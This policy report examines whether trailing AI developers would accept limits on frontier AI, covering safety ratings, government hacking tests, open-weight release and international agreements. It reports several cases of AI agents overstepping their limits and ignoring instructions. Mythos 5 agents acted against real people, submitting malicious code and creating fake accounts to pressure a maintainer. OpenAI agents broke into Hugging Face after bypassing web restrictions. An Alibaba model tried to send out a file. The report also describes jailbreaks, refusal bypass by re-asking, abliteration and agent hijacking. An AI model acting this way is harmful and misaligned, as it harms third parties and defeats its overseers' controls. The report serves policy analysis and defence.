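A national developer that is $L$ months behind the frontier protects its country only against restrictions that last longer than $L$ months. The public had an equivalent of Mythos Preview within nine weeks, whereas Moonshot needed about seven months to match it, and no middle-power developer had done so by early December. A country with its own developer would therefore have waited as long as everyone else.

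Longer restrictions now look more likely. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November. If leading developers regularly do the same, the best public model could stay well behind the best private one. National developers would then become more valuable, even if they remained several months behind the frontier.

Trailing developers have also been weakest at hacking, the skill that prompted the restriction. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models at turning browser flaws into working attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot has since removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that wants to test its power grid against a Mythos-class attacker would be able to do so sooner by negotiating access to Mythos than by paying a national company to build an equivalent.

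Restricting access to a dangerous model reduces misuse in the short run, but it also gives more governments a reason to fund a developer that might approach the frontier. That can make a slowdown harder to agree on. Guaranteed access for defensive work would weaken governments' reason to fund one, but the guarantee would have to hold even if policy in Washington changed, and after June a promise from Anthropic alone wouldn't be enough.

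### Canada, South Korea, the Emirates and India

Cohere sells to banks, governments and other organisations that want AI on their own systems. Its annualised revenue was about $240 million at the end of 2025, and the Canadian government has committed C$240 million towards its computing power. Like Mistral, it profits from distrust of foreign models. Stan reports that in October, Cohere said one of Alibaba's open models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere doesn't need the most capable model to win its customers, so a limit at the frontier would do it very little harm. It would lose more from strict testing or security rules that applied to every developer regardless of capability.

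South Korea's programme is closer to a race. In August 2025, the government chose five teams to build national models that would reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to eliminate teams in stages and give the rest more support. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, the internet company Naver and the games company NC. Naver lost partly because it had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, which officials thought defeated the purpose of a national model.

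The Korean teams' target is set as a percentage of the frontier, so if the leaders slowed, the teams could reach it sooner with the same money. However, a team that paused for safety would risk elimination at the next review. The government could remove that risk by changing the rules of its competition, which gives it more direct influence over its developers than Canada or France has.

The Emirates support several developers with state money, including the makers of the Falcon and K2 models. The state-backed fund MGX also holds stakes in two of the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi is building a very large data-centre campus with OpenAI as a main customer. If a slowdown reduced the leaders' growth, the Emirates would lose more as investors and landlords than they would gain as developers. The rulers can direct Emirati companies easily, but they depend on the United States for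 chips, so they would probably accept whatever limits it accepted.

India's national AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, much of it for subsidised computing power. In February 2026, Sarvam AI, a start-up the programme supports, presented a 105-billion-parameter model trained for Indian languages. Sagar Vishnoi of the Indian organisation Future Shift Labs told NDTV that countries like India should build evaluation systems and domestic computing instead of trying to copy frontier models. A limit set far above the level of Sarvam's model would barely affect India's plans, but the Indian government would want assurance that it could still buy the best models and chips.

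### Does a follower gain from limits on the leaders alone?

The Chinese start-ups partly fit the simplest account of a follower's interests, which is that it wants limits on its rivals but not on itself. That account needs several corrections.

A follower that learns from the leaders slows down when they do. Suppose a developer is four months behind, half of its progress depends on the leaders, and the leaders run at half speed for a year. The developer makes nine months' worth of progress instead of 12, so it ends the year only one month behind the leaders, but its models are three months behind where they would have been. This is a gain for a developer that sells a close substitute for Claude. The gain is smaller if the developer wants general AI, as Liang does, or if its government wants the most capable tools for its factories.

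In Liu Debing's terms, the leaders now earn much of their money from tasks that no other model can do. If they couldn't offer new capabilities, they would have to compete harder on price for existing ones, which is where followers earn their revenue. The leaders have far more compute and could sustain price cuts for a long time. Moonshot might then match Anthropic's capabilities but be unable to match it on cost.

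For some countries the claim is wrong. The United Arab Emirates owns stakes in leading developers, and any country that relies on American models for research or defence loses something when those models improve more slowly. But every country would benefit from a lower risk of losing control of AI, whether or not its own developers accepted limits, so each is tempted to let others slow down instead.

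The one-sided advantage would not last either, because Amodei's proposed rules apply to any company at or near the frontier. A follower would be exempt only until it caught up. After that, either the rules would apply to it too or the leaders would have a strong reason to abandon them.

### Can a developer far behind accept limits for free?

A ceiling on capability has no immediate effect on a developer that can't reach it. Suppose an agreement freezes the frontier for $T$ months, and a follower is $L$ months behind and advances at a speed $g$, where 1 is the old pace of the frontier. The agreement then restricts it for

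$$T-\frac{L}{g}$$

months, or not at all if that number is negative. In a two-year freeze, a developer four months behind at full speed would be free for four months and restricted for 20. A developer a year behind that moves at half speed would reach the ceiling just as the agreement expired.

So the claim holds for Sarvam, probably for Cohere and much less clearly for Mistral, which has new chips. It's false for Moonshot and DeepSeek. Those two would also lose market value before they reached the ceiling, because their investors have paid for the chance that they will overtake the leaders. If a credible limit led investors to value Moonshot at 30 times its June revenue instead of 117, its value would fall from $35 billion to $9 billion. The fall could be smaller, since the same limit would hold back its American rivals, but Moonshot is about to list its shares and has reason to fear it.

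Other limits would affect developers however far behind the frontier they are. A ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain capability would affect followers first, because most leaders don't publish theirs. Inspections and security rules cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one. If an agreement rationed advanced chips, a developer might have trouble buying enough to serve its customers, even if its model were far below the ceiling.

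Developers far behind the frontier also have a reason to refuse limits that would not constrain them today. Governments often fund a national company so that their country could move closer to the frontier in an emergency. A long agreement without a review date would remove that option, and South Korea might object to this more than to any effect of the agreement in its first year.

### Which groups could support limits

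| Group | Income or support | Gain if the leaders slow | Loss from slowing itself | Government's power to direct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese start-ups | API sales, private investors and growing state investment | Large: smaller lag and higher prices | Large if alone, moderate if all Chinese developers slow | Strong over releases and listings, weaker over training abroad |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | E-commerce, cloud and advertising | Moderate | Moderate; other profits cushion it | Strong |
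| Huawei | Chips, telecoms equipment and cloud | Moderate | Moderate, but larger if a deal lets Nvidia back in | Strong |
| Mistral | European companies and governments, ASML | Moderate | Small now, larger as its compute grows | Moderate: EU law and public contracts |
| Cohere | Companies and governments, Canadian support | Small | Small | Moderate |
| South Korean teams | State competition and parent companies | Moderate: the target gets easier | Elimination, unless the state changes the rules | Strong within the programme |
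| Emirati developers | State funds | Probably negative, because of stakes in the leaders | Small | Very strong, but subject to American chip licences |
| Sarvam and other Indian developers | Subsidised computing and local customers | Small | Very small | Moderate |

Canada and India have the least to lose from a ceiling at the frontier and could plausibly support one early if they kept access to good models and chips. France and South Korea could support a ceiling that left their developers some room to grow and was reviewed every year or two. Their main demand would probably be access to restricted models for defensive work, and the leaders would give up far less by granting that than by granting a share of the frontier.

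The Chinese start-ups won't restrain themselves voluntarily, but they could accept a limit that also bound the American leaders and every other Chinese developer, particularly if they were allowed to reach the capped level first. Alibaba and ByteDance could accept the same limit more easily. The Chinese government would have to impose it on both groups, and could present it at home as equality with the United States.

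## How carefully trailing developers test and release their models

Trailing developers influence what the leaders do, but they also release powerful models of their own, usually months after a leader has started selling something similar. These later releases may still add new danger, because most trailing developers publish much less evidence than the leaders do that they test and protect their models carefully, and many also publish their weights.

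### Safety frameworks and ratings

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index rates nine companies, five of which had published a safety framework by 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for safety framework | Published a framework | Answered the survey |
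|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the experts' grades.

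The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and autonomous replication, and whether outsiders can check them. The three leaders document such tests in some detail. Meta now runs more of them than it used to, internally and with outside testers, and its framework addresses loss of control. But the graders thought it handled chemical and biological risks poorly. They found little or nothing to assess for Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm.

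A company can publish a framework and still get a poor grade. xAI has published one, but no procedure connects its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The three companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French, so nationality doesn't explain the scores. Mistral, the French company, came last even though the European Union has the strictest AI law of the three jurisdictions.

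Moonshot and Cohere don't appear in the index. The institute chose companies partly from a public leaderboard dated 11 April, three months before Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out. Cohere published a framework in February 2025 that focuses on risks to its business customers.

Scores on the index depend heavily on what companies disclose. A developer that reports its tests privately to a regulator, or only in Chinese, will tend to score lower than one that posts a long system card in English. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the graders a guide to Chinese regulation, but six of the seven graders work in North America or Britain. Two of the indicators also have little to do with how carefully a company tests its models: whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that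 it's safe.

Companies can have many reasons for not reporting on their models. Seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their flagship models for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The Stanford team had to write the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, but also for Anthropic, which has the highest safety score in the table above.

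A low grade therefore suggests that outsiders can't tell which test result would make a company hold a model back, and is only weak evidence that the company runs no tests.

### What government testers found

Anyone can test a model once its weights are public, so American and British government testers don't need a Chinese developer's permission. In April, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks. The only hacking benchmark was a set of 285 difficult security puzzles. V4 solved an estimated 32% of them, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

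That evaluation covered V4's capabilities and cost, but not its safeguards. In UK AISI's testing, V4 occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse-engineering a program. The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

CAISI examined safeguards more closely in its July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It began with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. In September 2025, CAISI had found that agents built on an earlier DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 did far better, resisting all 31 publicly known attacks tried against it. It also held out longer than other open models against attacks CAISI tailored to it, though not as long as the American models.

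GLM-5.2 was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even with a public *jailbreak* (a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards). But it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

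The non-profit SaferAI reached a harsher conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is worded. An attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose would then get few refusals.

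CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may apply to its hosted service, but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. The comparison may be unfair to Z.ai's hosted service, but it is realistic for criminals who download the weights, since they would also run the model without those filters.

UK AISI and CAISI next tested Kimi K3 on the browser-exploit benchmark and the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They published their joint results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and just before the weights were due to be released.

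| Model | Score on browser exploits | Average step reached in the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Best American models | 76% | 28.5 |

The American models' average on browser exploits comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The testers switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their maximum capability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. Kimi K3 was therefore less capable at hacking than the American models, but its publicly available version was more likely to attempt it than theirs were.

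### Z.ai's two-week delay

Chinese developers have become more careful since then. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of how well the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners had access while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its protections. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that these protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks.

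Z.ai also published more about GLM-5.3 than it had about GLM-5.2, for which it reported no hacking results. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the browser-exploit benchmark and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

These precautions didn't satisfy Anthropic. Its own testers claimed in September that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos and that users could easily get harmful content from it, according to Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a test by the security firm Irregular is stronger evidence. Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled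 tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

The delay was a real precaution, and it set Z.ai back two weeks in a crowded market. It was also Z.ai's last chance to reconsider the release. The company acknowledged that once the weights were out, it couldn't control how people modified or used them.

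### What open release changes

A closed developer can watch how people use its model, block dangerous requests, ban accounts, fix weaknesses after someone finds them, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do these things only for customers of its own service. The published model keeps its training to refuse requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. One method, *abliteration*, edits the model's parameters so that it stops refusing. CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 therefore show how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting alone, and editing the model would make misuse easier still.

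Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A skilled attacker can sometimes get past Google's safeguards, so they are an imperfect baseline for judging the safeguards on an open model. Unlike the developer of an open model, however, Google can repair its model for every user when it learns of a jailbreak.

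There is some evidence that attackers use open models. Axios reports that in August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test* describes Russian-language forums where people discussed adapting GLM-5.2 for hacking within days of its release. GuidePoint sells security services, so it may have an interest in emphasizing threats, and people who discuss hacking on a forum may not carry out an attack. Neither case shows that attackers would have failed without an open model.

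### Have open models caught up with Mythos?

Hacking is the best test of whether open models merely repeat old capabilities, because Anthropic treated Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April it became the first model to complete a 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

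Kimi K3 completed the same attack in July, but only once in ten attempts, and it scored far below the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview on browser exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on browser exploits in August, but Z.ai ran that test itself and CAISI uses its own version of the benchmark, so a difference of a few points means little.

The clearest result came on 8 December. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest open model, with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old one. One is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro took over that network in three of ten attempts and Mythos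 5 in two of ten, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network.

Ten runs per model are too few to compare the two precisely. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs is about 7% to 65%, and for two in ten it is about 3% to 56%, so either model could be considerably better than the other on that network. The claim that they are comparable is based on their similar performance across all three networks.

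With the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, open models caught up with the Mythos class of last spring and summer, at least for attacks on small company networks. It's less clear whether they have caught up in turning newly found software flaws into working exploits. Kimi K3 was weakest at this, and the new networks don't test it directly.

Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still matched Mythos 5. This fits a suggestion in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that hacking ability may come from general improvements in reasoning, coding and working as an agent. If so, a developer can't make a strong coding model harmless just by leaving hacking out of its training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the British tasks, and a successful run cost about $42.

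Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected users and sold the public a version with safeguards against hacking, Fable 5. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot became the first developer to let anyone download a model with comparable hacking ability on those networks. When leaders restrict a dangerous capability, a developer months behind them can be the first to make it generally available.

### How much time the lag gives

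UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed model have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. They are ready in time if

$$a+p<L,$$

where $L$ is the lag, $a$ is the time they wait for access to the closed model, and $p$ is the time they need to find flaws and install the fixes.

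For Mythos Preview, $L$ was about seven months, at least for network attacks. Anthropic's launch partners had access from the start, so they could use all seven months. Most other organisations had to wait two months for Fable 5, which left them five months at most, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked some of the work they might have wanted to do. The lag gives less protection to organisations that aren't chosen as partners, and these tend to be smaller or outside the United States.

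How much a seven-month lag helps also depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose half of the computers still vulnerable to a flaw get the fix each month. After two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay, more than 70% remain vulnerable, and after seven months fewer than 1% do. If it takes six months to fix half of them, as it might with hospital equipment, 45% are still vulnerable when the open model arrives after seven months. A delay of weeks lets partners fix the worst flaws they find, but it can't replace the seven-month lag.

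Defenders with access to the newest closed models keep an advantage after an open model catches up with an older closed one. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if open models lag by seven months, the newest closed model can handle tasks $2^{7/4.7}\approx2.8$ times as long as the best open model can. When an attacker can download a model that completes four-hour tasks, a defender can use one that completes 11-hour tasks. A four-month lag would reduce the ratio to 1.8.

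Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, so the advantage may be larger. But that advantage helps only if the leaders let defenders use their newest models, and only where a better model can find and repair flaws faster than a worse one can exploit them.

### The defence of open release

The best argument for open release is that a closed model's safeguards can block a network's defenders as well as its attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to use American frontier models to investigate. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead. An analyst studying an attack has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker, and a filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell which of them sent it.

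Z.ai has built its public case on this argument. When it announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Volunteers who maintain such projects are rarely on a leading developer's list of approved partners, even when companies worldwide depend on their code.

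Open weights also help safety research. UK AISI researchers need them for some experiments, and much of what outsiders know about Chinese models' safeguards comes from tests that the developers couldn't have prevented.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. Leading developers share his worry about open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. However, OpenAI also loses customers to such models.

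Delangue is right that defenders need capable models without crude filters, and the Hugging Face case is hard to rebut. But it mainly supports giving more defenders access, which a leading developer could do without publishing anything. It would have to approve many more security teams in advance and keep its promise of access in a crisis. Where leading developers fail to do that, the case for open release becomes much stronger.

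Papadatos's point applies most to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which made a restricted capability available to everyone at once. It applies less to a model whose abilities have been on general sale for a year, since most attackers who want them could already have found a way to use them. The case for open release is weaker for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Developers can fix a software flaw in days once someone finds it, but a new vaccine takes months, and giving more people a capable model doesn't shorten that by much.

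### Incidents at the leading developers

The leaders' better documentation hasn't prevented serious incidents. Several graders praised OpenAI's risk assessments, but its agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, during a routine UK AISI hacking test, AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. They submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

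The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using one model widely inside the company before outside testers finished testing it.

Both incidents involved agents acting on their own, a danger that is greatest with the most capable agents. It can arise inside a company before any release, whether or not the company plans to publish the model's weights. For now, the leading developers probably face more of this danger than DeepSeek or Mistral do.

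That could change as trailing developers catch up. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The institute's graders gave the three leading developers between D and D+ for their plans to keep control of future AI, and failed every trailing developer they rated. A trailing developer that matches last summer's best models will have agents about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Government testers can download its model, but they can't see how closely the company monitors the agents it runs on its own servers.

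## Which developers an international agreement would have to cover

No agreement lets an outsider check how both Anthropic and Moonshot supervise their agents. AI companies have made four main sets of promises about advanced AI since 2024. A different group of companies signed each set, and no group includes every developer within a few months of the frontier.

### Who has promised what

The earliest promises also had the widest geographical spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below a limit they had set in advance. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) both signed. The frameworks were due by February 2025, but neither company had published one by June 2026.

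In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made separate commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the Chinese government. They agreed to test their models for dangers, employ safety teams, protect data and disclose their models' limitations. They didn't name a level of risk at which they would stop.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's duties into detailed steps. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including OpenAI and Mistral but not Meta, which had already announced its refusal (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Euronews, 2025). The Act still binds Meta. Signing mainly simplifies compliance, because the European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code.

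President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

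| Agreement | Main duties | Signatories | Notable absences | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework; stop if severe risks exceed a set limit | 20 companies, including the three leaders, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Twelve had published a framework by the end of 2025, by METR's count |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Test for dangers, employ safety teams, protect data, disclose limitations | 17 Chinese companies at first, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | All foreign companies | Little in public; none of those three had a published framework by June 2026 |
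| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Document models, respect copyright, assess and reduce severe risks | 26 companies at first, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Mistral | Meta; no Chinese developer was in the first group | Mostly private, in reports to the EU's AI Office |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board oversight | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Amazon, Microsoft, and all Chinese and European developers | Some controls existed already; companies needn't publish their audits |

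The Accord's members are all American, including Meta and xAI, which trail the frontier. Moonshot is not a member, although its Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Meta's newest model in October. The Accord's coverage of American companies is also incomplete, since Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, didn't sign. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies share safety information, does include Amazon and Microsoft, but its six members are all American too.

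It's hard to tell how much the Accord has changed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of its practices and that such controls don't always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

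The Seoul promise to stop is stricter, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause unilaterally since signing it. A company that doubts its rivals will keep such a promise has good reason to weaken or drop its own.

### What governments are discussing

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

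- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI plans to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

The G20 is a sensible place to try this, because it includes the governments of almost every country that has a developer near the frontier or hopes to have one. The main exception is the United Arab Emirates. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that America opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi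 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Britain hasn't set an example by legislating at home, and will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the countries that signed in July. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. China wants the organisation to focus on practical partnerships and on building AI capacity in poorer countries. None of the other members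 Xinhua names has a developer near the frontier, so the organisation could spread standards widely but do little to slow frontier development.

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing matter more for that. In September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

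The incident channel is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. Without shared definitions, one side could mistake the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said competition wouldn't affect the agreement, but he also said American companies needed to keep their lead. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami.

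### Who could undo a slowdown

None of these agreements or talks limits how fast developers advance. An agreement that did would need to cover any developer that could catch up with the leaders before the agreement ended. If the leaders run at half speed for a year, a fully independent follower catches up within that year if it starts less than six months behind, and a half-dependent one if it starts less than three months behind. Both limits double if the slowdown lasts two years.

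On 3 December, Moonshot was three months behind the leaders and Amazon just under six. If trailing developers don't depend on the leaders, an agreement to slow to half speed for a year would have to cover both. A two-year agreement would also have to cover DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was eight months behind by CAISI's estimate. A six-week agreement would need to cover only the leaders, as long as every other developer was at least three weeks behind.

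Which developers an agreement has to cover also depends on the danger it addresses. An agreement about rogue AI agents inside companies should start with the companies that run the most capable agents. An agreement about hacking tools has to include Moonshot, even if the leading developers never slow down, because anyone can download Moonshot's model.

### Thresholds

A treaty needs a rule for deciding which developers it covers, because a fixed list of companies would go out of date as new ones appear (Xiaomi entered the field only in 2025) and old ones fall behind. The most common rule is a threshold on the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ operations, above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and California's law sets it at $10^{26}$. A developer knows how many operations a training run will use before it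 starts, and inspectors can compare that number with the chips and electricity the developer has.

But developers keep learning to reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute required halves about every eight months. DeepSeek provides a rough check. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time, which comes to about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations at the usual six per parameter per token. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4, a weaker model from 21 months earlier, at about $2\times10^{25}$. V3 therefore falls below the EU's threshold, even though GPT-4 exceeds it.

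If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $a$ each year, a developer with compute $c$ can reach a capability that now takes $C$ after

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/c)}{\ln a}$$

years. The table applies this to a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold. AI now does part of the research, so the table also includes a tenfold gain.

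| Gain in efficiency per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $3.3\times10^{25}$ | $1.1\times10^{25}$ | 25 months |
| Fourfold | $2.5\times10^{25}$ | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | 20 months |
| Tenfold | $10^{25}$ | $10^{24}$ | 12 months |

Trailing developers benefit most from this because they can use everything the field has learned in the meantime. Distillation helps them too. If it cuts the compute they need by a factor of three, the 25 months in the top row become 13. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but the lower threshold would cover many more companies, most of them far from the frontier.

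A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, since it applies to any model that passes certain tests, however cheaply its developer trained it. But nobody knows the result until the model exists, and tests can miss abilities that a model shows only rarely. Kimi K3 completed the British network attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, a regulator who ran the test three times would have a 73% chance of seeing no success. Developers can also improve a model's performance after the test by giving it better tools.

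Company size is a poor substitute for either. California's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Moonshot would fall below that threshold at its June annualised revenue of $300 million.

Compute and capability thresholds work better together. An agreement could set a low compute threshold, revised every year, above which a developer would only have to register the training run and submit the model for testing. Heavier duties, such as hosting embedded evaluators or delaying the next model, would apply if the tests showed dangerous capabilities. A small developer would then lose little by registering, but would still face the full rules if it reached the frontier with little compute.

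### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because manufacturers know how many they made, data centres need large power supplies, and customs records show some of the chips' movement between the two. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the records from a random sample of chips against the training runs the developer had declared.

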